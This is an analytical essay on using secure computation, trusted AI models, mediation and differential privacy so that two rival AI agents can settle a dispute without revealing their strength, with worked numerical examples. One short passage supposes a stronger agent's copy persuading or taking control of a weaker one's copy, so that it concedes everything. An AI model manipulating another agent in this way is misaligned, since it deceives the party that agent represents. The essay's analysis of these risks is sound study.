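Instead of sending in copies, A and B could submit their secrets to one model that both trust. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such a model when a problem is too large or too vague for cryptography. The parties agree on the model, a prompt, and limits on its inputs and outputs. For example, A and B might each submit a confidential report on their forces, ask for A's chance of winning, and allow only a whole number from 0 to 100 as the answer.

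The proposal requires three properties:

- **Statelessness.** The model keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- **Controlled information flow.** Data can leave only by the agreed route, and both sides can verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in place.
- **A trustworthy and capable model.** It can do the task and doesn't favour either side.

Shumailov and colleagues say all three are only partly achievable today. The Nvidia chips they considered had no built-in way to guarantee that a model retained nothing, so operators had to switch them off and on again. The researchers imagine building a model into its own chip, X-raying the chip to compare it with the blueprints, and running it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

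Verification is also difficult. For full attestation, A and B need a model whose parameters are public, but B could then experiment on its own copy to find inputs that mislead the model. Nobody can prove that the model answers correctly either, because a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical definition.

To test capability, Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small networks in which each point had one of three colours, and asked it whether any connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. Google has since replaced this small model, so the score is weak evidence about current ones. More usefully, they noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check the colours than at checking them itself.

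Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, present what they describe as the first working design of this kind. They found that running a model in a trusted execution environment does not by itself keep its inputs private, because the model's answers can reveal what it has read. They therefore trained the model not to repeat sensitive inputs and added a monitor that rewrites answers that paraphrase them. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points in the model's performance on other tasks.

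However, Duddu and He count an input as confidential if it doesn't appear in the output. This is a weaker guarantee than A and B need. A verdict of 0.4 doesn't include B's strength, but A can work out from it that B's strength is 90.

### The price of flexibility

A and B can read a fixed program line by line and try it on invented inputs. They know that a/(a+b) depends on only two numbers. If they use a model, attestation can confirm which one ran, but they can't predict its answer to every possible report. Without stating anything false, B could write thousands of versions of its report, try them on its own copy of the model, and submit the one that makes B look strongest.

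If each side sends a copy, A's copy can point out such tricks, but the result then depends partly on which copy argues better. If A is more capable, its copy might persuade a weak B's copy to concede nearly 0.7, or take control of that copy and make it concede everything. The box would have deleted the conversation, so B could not tell whether its copy signed the treaty for a good reason or was tricked into signing.

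B could protect itself by setting a limit in advance, as the buyer does with a budget. If a strong B forbids its copy to concede more than 0.5, it will do at least as well as it expects to do by fighting. But B can set the right limit only if it knows A's strength. If A secretly had a strength of 210 instead of 60, it would have a 0.7 chance of beating a strong B and would rather fight than accept less than 0.6. B's limit would then rule out every peaceful deal, even though its copy could see that B should concede more.

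A and B could combine the two approaches by having their copies write the program and an ordinary computer run it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a model writes a circuit for a cryptographic protocol to compute. The copies could examine the secret weapons, decide which factors matter and write a simulation that includes them. The calculation would be exact, and clever wording could not change its result. But the program could reveal how the weapons work, so A and B might never be able to read it and would still have to trust their copies to have written a fair one.

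## The case that secrecy is not the main obstacle

Suppose the cryptography and the hardware work perfectly, so A and B can run any conflict simulation and see only the verdict. A sceptic can still expect them to fight, because B may lie about its strength, A may not believe a verdict that comes without reasons, and either of them may refuse to take part.

### A lie that nobody sees

When B is weak, its strength is 40, and if it reports this truthfully, the simulation gives A a 0.6 chance of winning. If B enters 90 instead, the computed chance falls to 0.4. Under a treaty that sets A's share at this computed chance plus 0.05, the lie cuts A's share from 0.65 to 0.45 and raises B's from 0.35 to 0.55.

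A weak B would therefore enter 90, the same number a strong B would enter truthfully. The verdict is 0.4 in both cases, so A learns nothing from it. A can work this out in advance. It still thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, so it expects 0.54 from demanding 0.7, which is better than a treaty that always gives it 0.45. A therefore demands 0.7, and war follows with probability 0.4, as it would without a simulation.

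A more secure protocol would not stop B from lying about its input, because the cryptographic definition of security does not cover input substitution. A secure protocol only has to do as well as an imaginary honest third party. B could lie to that third party too, which cannot see inside B's data centres. Zero-knowledge proofs and authentication codes can force B to stick to the number it entered, but they don't show that the number matches B's actual machines.

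Privacy even makes lying safer. If B publicly claimed a strength of 90, A's spies or B's own allies might contradict it. In a private simulation, only B sees the number it enters, so nobody else can contradict it.

### Which functions reward honesty

Whether a party gains by lying about its input depends partly on what the parties are computing. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out which functions self-interested parties will compute honestly. In their model, each party sends its input to a trusted centre, which applies the function and announces the result to everyone. Each party's first priority is to learn the right answer, and its second is for the others to get a wrong one. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish it, but would rather be the only author.

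Suppose three parties each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether the number of 1s is even, a function called parity. If one party enters the opposite of its true bit, the announced answer is always reversed. That party can reverse it back and learn the truth, while the others believe a false answer. The parties therefore can't rely on one another to enter their true bits.

Now suppose they want to know which bit most of them hold. If a party with a 1 enters a 0, the centre will announce 0 unless both of the others hold a 1. When the liar hears 0, it can't tell whether the others hold two 0s, which would make the answer right, or one of each, which would make it wrong. Because lying can leave a party unsure of the majority, it does better to tell the truth, so the majority function passes.

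For yes-or-no functions of this kind, Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that honesty is stable exactly when no party can always reverse the answer by changing its bit, and no party whose bit matters can hold a value that settles the answer by itself. For example, if the question is whether anyone holds a 1, a party with a 1 already knows the answer and can mislead the others by entering a 0.

When only two parties take part, with one bit each, every function whose answer depends on their bits breaks one of the two conditions. The formula a/(a+b) produces a number rather than a yes or no, but it has the same weakness. B knows that A's strength is 60, so it can calculate the true verdict by itself and loses nothing by making A's verdict wrong. Even if B didn't know A's strength, it could enter 90, see a verdict of 0.4, and deduce that A's strength is 60.

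Payments can make some of these functions safe. The centre can pay a small sum to any party that declares a bit that settles the answer. A party without this bit won't claim to have it, because it would risk getting the answer wrong. Payments also make it safe to compute the highest of several numbers, while the median is safe without them. They can't make parity safe if the inputs are independent. But if each party's input gives it some information about the others', payments can make every yes-or-no function safe. The centre offers each party a bet on what the others will declare, at odds that are good only if that party has told the truth. This might work for A and B, since A's spies know something about B.

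However, the parties in this model care only about money and who knows the answer, while B also cares about its share of the stakes. A weak B gains 0.2 of the stakes by lying, so a small payment would not stop it. Even if the function met both conditions, B would lie about its input if the wrong answer got it a better treaty. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the theory to parties that want to learn the answer, keep others from learning it, hide their own inputs and discover those of others. They covered all 24 ways of ranking these four wishes, but none of the four is for a larger share of a disputed prize.

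### Checking what B enters

The best reply to the sceptic is that A doesn't have to trust B to report its own strength. B's data centres could contain sealed meters that count the working processors and sign the total. B would enter the signed total, and the protocol would check the signature without showing A the total or the signature. If B were weak, it could not enter 90, because it would have no signature for that number. Inspectors could sign B's figures in the same way after a visit.

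A signature shows which device produced a figure, but not that the figure is true. B could borrow machines from an ally on the day of the count, feed the meter false readings, or extract its key and sign whatever it liked. In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel (2021) notes that people who rely on a similar device, a tamper-proof camera that signs its own pictures, have to trust the manufacturer and the physical protection, which is more ad hoc than cryptography.

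Because B wants to look strong, it only has to show weapons that it has. Arms inspectors often have a harder task because they must rule out hidden weapons, and Garfinkel warns that proving something doesn't exist anywhere in a country should be much harder than proving that something does. But a forecast also depends on whether B has serious weak points, and no meter could confirm a claim that it has none.

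Inspectors also see the secrets they certify, so A and B would need inspectors they both trust. A physical zero-knowledge proof could avoid this problem by demonstrating a fact about an object without revealing anything else. For example, Garfinkel cites a proposed method for showing that a country is disposing of a genuine nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. But A and B would need a different test for each kind of weapon, and A can't help design a test for a weapon it has never heard of.

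B could also let an auditor check its figures later. Before the simulation, B publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the figures without revealing them, and the protocol checks that B enters the same ones. Two years later, B reveals the figures and shows the auditor the exploits and network maps behind them. These may be out of date by then, so B loses little by showing them. The auditor still has to establish what B had two years earlier. Trusted timestamps would help, because they prove that a record existed by a certain date. If B had timestamped its inventory every month since long before the dispute, then to fake the record it would have had to start lying before it knew which lies would be useful.

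An audit deters B only if the expected penalty is larger than the 0.2 of the stakes that a weak B gains by lying. The penalty has to exceed 0.4 of the stakes if the audit catches half of all false figures, and twice the stakes if it catches one in ten, which may be more than B owns. To make sure the penalty can be collected, B could hand over a deposit before the simulation. Otherwise A might have to collect it by force, after B has used its false figures to get a better treaty and spent two years growing stronger under it.

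All of these checks require some of the outside trust that secure computation was meant to remove, and they could be expensive. Garfinkel makes a similar point about smart contracts that depend on outside events, where he thinks giving people enough incentive to report accurately could require large expenditures. But B might still prefer these checks to a visit from A's inspectors, because the meter or auditor needs only the facts that go into the simulation, and A doesn't have to see any of them while they still matter.

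### A verdict without reasons

Suppose B's 90 is genuine. A was fairly confident of winning, but the simulation gives it a 0.4 chance. In an ordinary negotiation, A could ask why, and B would have to point to something A could examine. The simulation is designed to hide that evidence, so A can't tell whether the result reflects a real weapon, a false input, a bug or a rigged program.

The more likely A thinks a false verdict is, the less the verdict should change its mind. Suppose A believes that if B is weak, there is a 1 in 10 chance that cheating or error would produce a verdict of 0.4. If A initially thinks B is strong with probability 0.4, the verdict raises this to 0.87, and A asks for only 0.5. But if A initially thinks the probability is 0.05, the verdict raises it to only 0.34. A still thinks B is probably weak, so it demands 0.7, and B fights. When B is in fact strong, the verdict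 is therefore least convincing if A started out confident that B was weak, even though that is when A most needs correcting.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes the same difficulty with a "mock fight" deal, in which each side takes a share equal to its chance of winning. One side may suspect the other of bluffing about that chance and have no objective way to check. A real war provides better evidence, because the loser can see what is defeating it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, cited in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), argued that wars start because the two sides disagree about which is stronger, and stop once they agree.

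If A has signed an enforceable treaty that covers every possible result of the simulation, it is bound to act on the result even if it doesn't believe it. A's opinion of the simulation therefore matters only when it decides whether to sign. But if nobody can enforce the treaty, disbelief gives A a reason to break it.

A can also test the simulation before relying on it. Garfinkel gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports whether a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about its contents. The dog can't explain its reasons, but its handlers can test it on bags they packed themselves. Similarly, A and B could run the simulation on invented forces and on past conflicts. Suppose these tests, together with good checks on the inputs, convinced A that the chance of a false verdict was only 1 in 100. Even if A had initially given B a 0.05 chance of being strong, a verdict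 that B is strong would raise this to 0.84, and A would settle. However, testing the program doesn't catch false inputs, and there may be no past conflict that resembles a war between AI agents.

Another option is to release part of the explanation, such as whether B's advantage comes from having more machines or from being able to attack A's software. This would make the verdict easier to believe, but it would also help A look for the weapon. If the treaty includes a later audit, A could instead get the full explanation once the secrets no longer matter. That would be too late to reassure A about the first verdict, but it might make A more willing to believe the next one.

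### Refusing to take part

A and B are in danger of fighting because they know too little about each other, and the same ignorance may stop them from agreeing to a simulation. If A suspects that B has weapons A can't imagine, it has to consider that B might use one of them to rig the program or steal A's secrets from it. Even discussing the program could be risky, because if B insists that it model a certain kind of attack in detail, A may guess where B's strength lies.

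Each side will also draw conclusions from the other's refusal. In the usual argument about inspections, A takes B's refusal as a sign of weakness, because a strong B would have offered proof. Refusing a conflict simulation could instead be a sign of strength, because a strong B has more valuable secrets to lose.

Suppose meters and inspectors have solved the problem of false inputs, and A offers the treaty that gives A its chance of winning plus 0.05. A strong B would get 0.55 by signing and 0.5 by fighting, so it will refuse if it expects leaks to reduce its payoff by more than 0.05. Suppose half of strong Bs refuse for this reason. If nobody else refused, A would conclude that any B that refused was strong, and would ask for only 0.5. A weak B would then get 0.5 by refusing and only 0.35 by signing, so some weak Bs would refuse too.

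This stabilizes when a B that refuses is equally likely to be weak or strong. A then expects the same payoff from demanding 0.5 or 0.7. If it demands 0.7 three times in four, a weak B expects 0.35 from refusing, the same as from the treaty, so no additional weak Bs have a reason to refuse. But strong Bs that refuse go to war three times in four, so the overall chance of war is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15.

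The sceptic is right that some agents would refuse to take part and that some of those would fight, but the chance of war is still well below the 0.4 that A and B faced without a simulation. Secrecy also affects whether agents take part. If better protection against leaks cut the share of strong Bs that refuse from a half to a quarter, the chance of war would fall to 0.075.

A and B could reduce the problem further by signing the treaty before B knows whether it will be weak or strong. A B that already knows it is strong refuses if it expects to lose more than 0.05 from leaks. If B decides earlier, it has only a 0.4 chance of being strong and bearing that loss, so it would accept as long as a strong B would lose less than 0.125. This requires that B be unable to back out once it learns its strength. AI agents may find such arrangements easier than governments do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's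 *Taboo “equilibrium”* models bargaining between agents that can make commitments that depend on each other's programs, and can open or close information channels before they bargain.

Preparing for a simulation that is then called off could also make matters worse. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies a state that can pay to learn its own strength in private, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests. It shows that a rival's attempts to get a better deal encourage the state to do this, and that bargaining sometimes breaks down as a result. B would similarly have to measure its forces to provide data for a simulation. If it then withdrew, it would have private information that it might never have collected otherwise.

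### A mediator who keeps secrets

Hörner and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of lying without requiring anyone to check the inputs. They analysed a mediator who talks to each side in private and then proposes a settlement, which either side can reject by going to war. The mediator can't enforce anything and knows only what the two sides choose to report.

In their model both sides have secrets, so suppose now that A and B each have a strength of 30 or 90, with equal probability, and each knows only its own. Fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong side beats a weak one three times in four, so the strong side expects 0.65 and the weak side 0.15. Two equal sides expect 0.4 each. A strong side would reject an even split, because it expects 0.525 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength.

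The formulas in *Mediation and Peace* give the following results for the best possible mediator, and for the best outcome of open talks in which both sides honestly announce their strength to each other:

| | Mediator | Open talks |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Even split | Even split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.65 for the strong side 7 times in 9, otherwise an even split | 0.65 for the strong side |
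| Both strong | Even split 1 time in 3, otherwise war | Even split 1 time in 7, otherwise war |
| Overall chance of war | 17% | 21% |

Under either procedure, the risk of war deters weak sides from lying about their strength. A weak side that claims to be strong gets a better deal if its opponent is weak, but may end up in a war it will probably lose if its opponent is strong. The table shows the smallest risk of war that makes lying unprofitable.

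The mediator needs less of this risk because she can hide how strong a side's opponent is. In open talks, a strong side that knows its opponent is weak won't accept less than 0.65. The mediator sometimes proposes an even split to such a side without revealing the opponent's strength. A strong side that receives this proposal faces a weak opponent with a 2 in 5 chance and a strong one with a 3 in 5 chance. On those odds it expects exactly 0.5 from fighting, so it is willing to accept. This reduces the reward for claiming to be strong, so the mediator can let two strong sides make peace more often.

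Hörner and colleagues proved that such a mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. Mediation does better than open talks when war is very costly, or when strong opponents are neither too common nor too rare. Otherwise, the two do equally well. They compared mediation only with simple talks, and longer conversations might do better, although mediation kept its advantage in the extensions they tried. Fey and Ramsay had earlier found no advantage for private mediation in their model. Hörner and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each side's secret in that model was its cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning.

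Secure computation could replace the mediator. The program would take each side's reported strength, make the random choices and release only a proposed settlement, not a forecast of the outcome. This weakens the sceptic's case, because secrecy here directly lowers the chance of war even though the program cannot detect lies.

However, the program would have to be able to end the talks without a deal. When both sides are strong, it does so two times in three, even though both would prefer an even split to the 0.4 they expect from fighting. If A and B could run it again, a weak side would have little to fear from lying. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may be no more effective than open talks. It is easy to write a program that stops after one attempt, but much harder to keep A and B from starting another or negotiating in some other way.

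The strong side also expects 0.525 whether it uses the mediator or fights, so even a slight fear of leaks would keep it away. If meters or inspectors could verify both strengths, the program wouldn't need the threat of war to keep either side honest. It could always propose 0.65 for a strong side against a weak one and an even split otherwise, and both sides would accept.

### Garfinkel's doubts about political effects

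Garfinkel thinks that computing on confidential data could eventually make verifying agreements between countries less intrusive, but he assumes this would take very large advances in both AI and the efficiency of such computing. He concludes that it is too early to predict that any of the new cryptographic technologies will be as transformative as earlier ones, though he considers the field well worth following.

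He wrote most of this in 2017 and made modest revisions in 2021. AI systems and confidential hardware have improved a great deal since then, which weakens his technical doubts more than his doubts about people and institutions. He points out, in discussing blockchains, that citizens who say they distrust banks and governments may still trust them more than complicated and unproven cryptography. AI agents might be better than citizens at judging a proof, but the companies or governments behind them might still have to approve a treaty that relied on one.

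He also argues that existing institutions often provide enough trust, so new technology has less to add. This objection is weaker for A and B, because two agents on the verge of war may have no court or police force that both accept.

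## How much the verdict itself reveals

Even if both sides enter true figures and follow the protocol, the verdict can reveal B's secret strength to A. Suppose A's strength is 60 and A knows that the program computes a/(a+b), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If the verdict is exactly 0.6, A can solve 60/(60+b) = 0.6 and find that B's strength is 40. If the verdict is only "between 0.5 and 0.75", A can still work out that B's strength is between 20 and 60.

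Even an honest third party could not prevent this output leakage, so neither better cryptography nor switching technology helps. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes that the same leakage occurs when the parties put their secrets into trusted hardware. Cryptographers often call this leakage "acceptable", but Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) object in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* that it is not always so. A and B can reduce the leakage only by changing what the simulation releases.

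### Measuring the leak in bits

One way to measure leakage is by how much the verdict reduces A's uncertainty, or entropy. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If A thinks B is weak with probability q, its uncertainty in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q).

A starts with q = 0.6, so its uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits. An exact verdict of 0.6 or 0.4 reveals all 0.97 bits, because A can then tell which kind of B it faces.

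Now suppose the simulation releases only the winner of one lottery, weighted by the forecast:

1. A wins with probability 0.6 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. Overall, A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.
2. If A wins, the probability that B is weak rises to 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. A's uncertainty is then 0.89 bits.
3. If B wins, the probability that B is weak falls to 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A's uncertainty is then 1 bit, slightly more than before.
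4. A's average uncertainty after the draw is 0.52 × 0.89 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.94 bits. The draw has revealed about 0.03 bits.

The lottery therefore leaks about one thirty-fifth as much as the exact forecast, though A and B receive the same shares on average.

One side can learn much more than the other from the same verdict. *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) describes three people worth 20, 15 and 17 million dollars who ask whether the first is the richest. Each initially thinks that the others could have any whole number of millions from 10 to 100. The answer is yes, so the first person can cut the possible combinations of the others' wealth from 8,281 to 121. The other two learn only that the first has at least as much as anyone else. In the running example, B already knows A's strength, so B learns nothing new from the forecast.

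Individual secrets are easier to hide in a large group. Prompted by the Boston pay surveys, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much an average salary reveals about one participant. With at least five other honest participants, the average removed less than 5% of the attacker's uncertainty about that person's salary, and it took 24 to bring this below about 1%. With only two participants, as with A and B, each can double the average, subtract its own salary and find the other's exactly.

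### What a leaked bit is worth

Ah-Fat and Huth also measure leaks by what an attacker can do with the information, because the number of bits leaked does not measure how much damage a leak does. One measure is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in a single try. Another, g-entropy, assigns a reward to each guess, so that some mistakes can matter more than others.

By the first measure, the lottery reveals nothing. Before the draw, A's best guess is that B is weak, which is right 60% of the time. After the draw, A's best guess is right 69% of the time if A won and 50% if B won, so on average A is still right 60% of the time.

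For the second measure, we ask how much A would gain by using the verdict to choose a demand instead of treating it as binding. Without a verdict, A expects 0.54. With an exact verdict, it would demand 0.7 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong B, and expect 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the leak is worth 0.08 of the stakes to A. After a lottery draw, A still expects 0.54, because the draw never gives it a reason to change its demand. At most, the draw makes A indifferent between demanding 0.5 and 0.7.

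An enforceable treaty signed beforehand would stop A from using the verdict in this way. But the leaked information could still help A in a later dispute, or in an attack that the treaty failed to prevent.

### Asking again

A yes-or-no verdict on whether A is at least as strong as B reveals at most one bit of information. But if A can run the simulation again with different inputs, it can halve the range of B's possible strengths each time. Suppose A knows only that B's strength is a whole number from 1 to 128. A enters 64 and learns that it is at least as strong, so B's strength is 64 or less. It enters 32 and learns that B is stronger. After entering 48, 40, 36, 38 and 39, A knows that B's strength is 40. Seven verdicts were enough to find one value among 128, and ten would be enough for 1,024.

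Some inputs reveal more than others. Mardziel and colleagues consider two parties with secret numbers from 1 to 10, where the second party learns whether the first number is less than or equal to its own. If the second party has a 5, either answer leaves five possibilities. If it has a 1 and the answer is yes, the first number must also be 1. Baccarini and colleagues explain that an attacker can calculate in advance which input would reveal the most on average. This calculation doesn't help when the output is an average salary, because the attacker can subtract whatever it entered.

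Answers that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. If a party whose number is 5 learns that the other party's number is at most 5, and then that it is at least 5, it knows the other number is 5.

Repeating the lottery would eventually reveal the forecast too. If A and B ran it 101 times and A guessed that B was weak whenever A won most of the draws, A would be right about 98% of the time.

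Binding verdicts discourage some of these questions, because if A enters 32 instead of 60, it must accept a smaller share. Non-binding practice runs lack this deterrent, so they are particularly dangerous if they use real secrets rather than invented forces.

### Finding a weak point with a battle plan

A realistic simulation might let each side enter a battle plan, since a fight's outcome depends on what both sides do. A could then use its plan to search for B's weak point.

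Suppose B has one weak point, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, and A considers the north and the south equally likely. To make the effect easy to calculate, assume that an attack on the right place halves B's strength, while an attack on the wrong place costs A 20 of its 60. A enters a plan to attack the north. These are the possible forecasts:

| | Weak point in the north | Weak point in the south |
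|---|---|---|
| B is weak (40) | 60/(60+20) = 0.75 | 40/(40+40) = 0.5 |
| B is strong (90) | 60/(60+45) = 0.57 | 40/(40+90) = 0.31 |

All four numbers differ, so A can learn both B's strength and the location of its weak point from one exact forecast. Together these are 0.97 + 1 = 1.97 bits, which is everything A wanted to know. With ten possible places, A could enter a plan that sent a different number of attackers to each, and would again need only one run if each number led to a different forecast.

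A does not have to lie to do this. It may really intend to attack the north, and no meter or inspector could certify otherwise. Against a weak B, the probe even raises A's average forecast, from 0.6 without an attack to 0.625 with an attack on a randomly chosen place. But B would see the same forecast. It could tell from a 0.75 that A had found the weak point, and might be able to repair it before A attacked.

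A lottery makes the probe much less informative but doesn't make it safe. Suppose A knows that B is weak and enters the attack on the north. A wins the draw with probability 0.75 if the weak point is there and 0.5 if it is not. If A loses, the probability that the weak point is in the south rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If a wrong guess hurts A 1.5 times as much as a right guess helps it, a sneak attack is worthwhile once A is more than 60% sure. A would therefore attack the south after losing the draw, even though the draw reveals only about 0.05 bits on average.

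A and B could prevent the simplest version of this by letting the program choose the plans based on the weapons each side enters. But unless somebody checks A's list, A could enter only weapons that work against the north, and so still control part of the question.

### Coarser verdicts

If A knows only that B's strength is a whole number from 1 to 100, with each equally likely, A's uncertainty about it is 6.6 bits. An exact forecast reveals all 6.6 bits. If A's input is 60, a forecast that gives only one of four equal bands reveals an average of 1.5 bits, because only three of the bands are possible and each fits many strengths.

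But coarse bands hide little if A already knows a lot about B. In the running example, A knows that B's strength is either 40 or 90. A can work out which from the band "between 0.5 and 0.75", or from hearing which side is stronger. Either verdict reveals the same 0.97 bits as an exact forecast. So A and B have to choose the bands based on what each already suspects, which they may not want to tell each other.

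Any settlement that always gives A more against a weak B than against a strong one reveals B's strength to A. A lottery avoids this by making the same settlement possible in both cases. However, the loser may want to break the treaty, because a strong B that loses the whole stakes gets nothing but would expect 0.5 from fighting.

A compromise is to draw between two less extreme settlements. If B is weak, A gets 0.7 with probability 0.75 and 0.3 otherwise. If B is strong, these probabilities are reversed. A still receives an average of 0.6 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. The following table compares this with the other two verdicts:

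| Verdict | A's belief afterwards that B is weak | Average leak | Most that either side could gain by fighting instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of 0.6 or 0.4 | 1 or 0 | 0.97 bits | Nothing |
| Draw between shares of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.82 or 0.33 | 0.18 bits | 0.2 |
| Draw for the whole stakes | 0.69 or 0.5 | 0.03 bits | 0.5 |

The verdict that reveals the least therefore needs the strongest enforcement. If A and B can rely on an outside enforcer, or on commitments built into their own programs, they can use the full lottery. Otherwise they may have to reveal more to get a settlement that both will keep.

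Ah-Fat and Huth developed a general method for choosing such compromises. They replace the agreed function with an approximate one by adding random "virtual inputs", which they choose by solving an optimisation problem that balances privacy against accuracy. They note that people would hardly tolerate this in an election, where the result has to be exact. A forecast of a war is uncertain anyway, so A and B can accept some distortion.

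### One run with fixed inputs

A and B can prevent the binary search by agreeing to run the simulation only once. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption with a joint key make this easy to enforce, because neither can get a second verdict without the other's help. A trusted execution environment can create new keys each time it starts, so that inputs encrypted for one run cannot be decrypted in another.

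It is hard to decide what to do if a run fails, because A could pretend that its computer had crashed and ask to start again with a different input. A and B can guard against this by committing in advance to their inputs and to the random numbers that decide the lottery. A repeated run would then produce the same verdict and reveal nothing new.

Some disputes may still need several runs, for example to forecast a conflict at different dates. *BlindStep* (2026) describes a protocol for reasoning over several parties' private data. Its guarantee covers a series of runs only if the parties fix the public settings beforehand, and the total leak is then the combined leak from all the runs. The guarantee would not cover A's seven-step search for B's strength, because A chose settings after seeing earlier results.

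Information also accumulates more slowly if the secrets change between runs. Baccarini and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which one participant's salary stays the same and half of the others are replaced. The second calculation revealed about 30% as much about that salary as the first. A and B have no other participants to replace, but B's strength might change enough in a year to make an old verdict much less useful.

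Even if A commits to an attack on the north before its one run of the simulation, it can still learn from an exact forecast where the weak point is. To prevent that, A and B have to change what the verdict reveals.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a way to guarantee that a verdict says little about a secret, whatever the recipient already knows. Let M(b) be the verdict when B's strength is b, with A's input held fixed. The program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring strengths b and b′ and any set S of possible verdicts,

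Pr[M(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(b′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. Two databases are usually neighbours if they differ in one person's record. To hide whether B is weak or strong, we have to treat 40 and 90 as neighbours.

The full lottery already meets this definition, with ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A wins with probability 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which kind of B it faces, and otherwise B wins, so neither result is more than 1.5 times as likely for one kind of B as for the other. The result can therefore change A's odds that B is weak by a factor of at most 1.5. Those odds start at 3 to 2 and move to either 9 to 4 or 1 to 1, which correspond to the probabilities of 0.69 and 0.5 calculated earlier.

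The figure of 0.03 bits is correct only if A's initial belief is 0.6, and B may not know what A's spies have told A. The guaranteed factor of 1.5 holds whatever they said. Repeated draws weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. Ten draws have an ε of about 4.1, so A's odds could change by a factor of up to 58.

The usual alternative is to add noise to the forecast itself. The standard Laplace mechanism adds a random error whose average size is the largest difference between neighbouring results, divided by ε. Here the forecasts for a weak and a strong B differ by 0.2. To match the lottery's ε of 0.41, A and B would have to add an average error of 0.49 to a number between 0 and 1. An ε of 4 would reduce the average error to 0.05, but A's odds that B is strong could then change by up to a factor of 55. A and B would also have to generate the noise jointly inside the protocol, because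 a side that knew the noise could subtract it.

Noise works much better for hiding small details. If two strengths count as neighbours only when they differ by 1, the forecast changes by at most 0.016 between them. With ε = 1, the average error is also 0.016. This much noise would hide whether B has one extra machine, but not whether its strength is 40 or 90, which are 50 steps apart. A conflict simulation has only a few parties, and its result should depend strongly on each input. *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (2020) warns that differential privacy becomes less useful under either condition.

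No verdict that gives A a share between 0 and 1 could have a smaller ε than the lottery and still give A an average share of 0.6 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. The lottery works like randomized response, in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully only some of the time. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved in *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) that when each party has one private bit, no back-and-forth protocol is more accurate than having each party publish a randomized version of its bit with the same differential privacy.

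For longer secrets, secure computation can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy. Suppose A and B each have a list of n yes-or-no facts, such as which known exploits they hold, and want to count how many answers differ. According to *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2026), a trusted third party that sees both lists can add noise of about 1/ε, however long the lists are. Two parties who exchange messages without cryptographic assumptions face an error that grows roughly with the square root of n. For 10,000 facts, the error would be on the order of 100 instead of 1/ε. *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, by McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, proved lower bounds of this kind on the error, and *Accuracy-privacy tradeoffs for two-party differentially private protocols*, by Goyal, Mironov and colleagues (2013), found limits on the accuracy of any yes-or-no function.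 The parties can recover the lost accuracy by using secure multiparty computation to imitate the third party, as *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) explains.

### Refusing to answer

B could refuse any simulation that would reveal too much to A, instead of distorting the verdict. Mardziel and colleagues designed a way to make this decision. Each party sets a limit on how sure the others may become about its secret, and estimates what they already believe. It then calculates what they would believe after each possible verdict, and refuses to take part if any verdict would make them surer than the limit allows.

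Suppose B doesn't want A to be more than 80% sure of B's strength. B refuses an exact forecast, which would make A certain, but accepts the lottery, which would make A at most 69% sure. If A has already seen one lottery draw, B updates its estimate of A's beliefs before deciding whether to allow another.

B has to consider every possible verdict because a refusal can itself reveal the secret. If B allowed an exact verdict of 0.4 but blocked one of 0.6, A would know from the block that B was weak. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user learns from a database that three numbers add up to 15, then asks for the largest. The database refuses because the answer would reveal one of the numbers. If the largest were more than 5, the answer wouldn't let the user work out any number for certain, so the refusal shows that all three are 5.

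A refusal is safe if A could have predicted it without knowing B's secret. B's rule meets this condition if it depends only on the proposed program, the earlier verdicts and publicly known estimates and limits. Under such a rule, B will refuse some simulations whose actual verdict would have been harmless.

Mardziel and colleagues describe two methods. In the simpler one, each party makes this check before the protocol starts. Because it doesn't know the others' secrets, it has to allow for all their possible values. In the second method, the check runs inside the protocol, which can use the actual secrets and so needs to refuse less often. Each party then receives either the answer or a refusal, and the others must not find out which.

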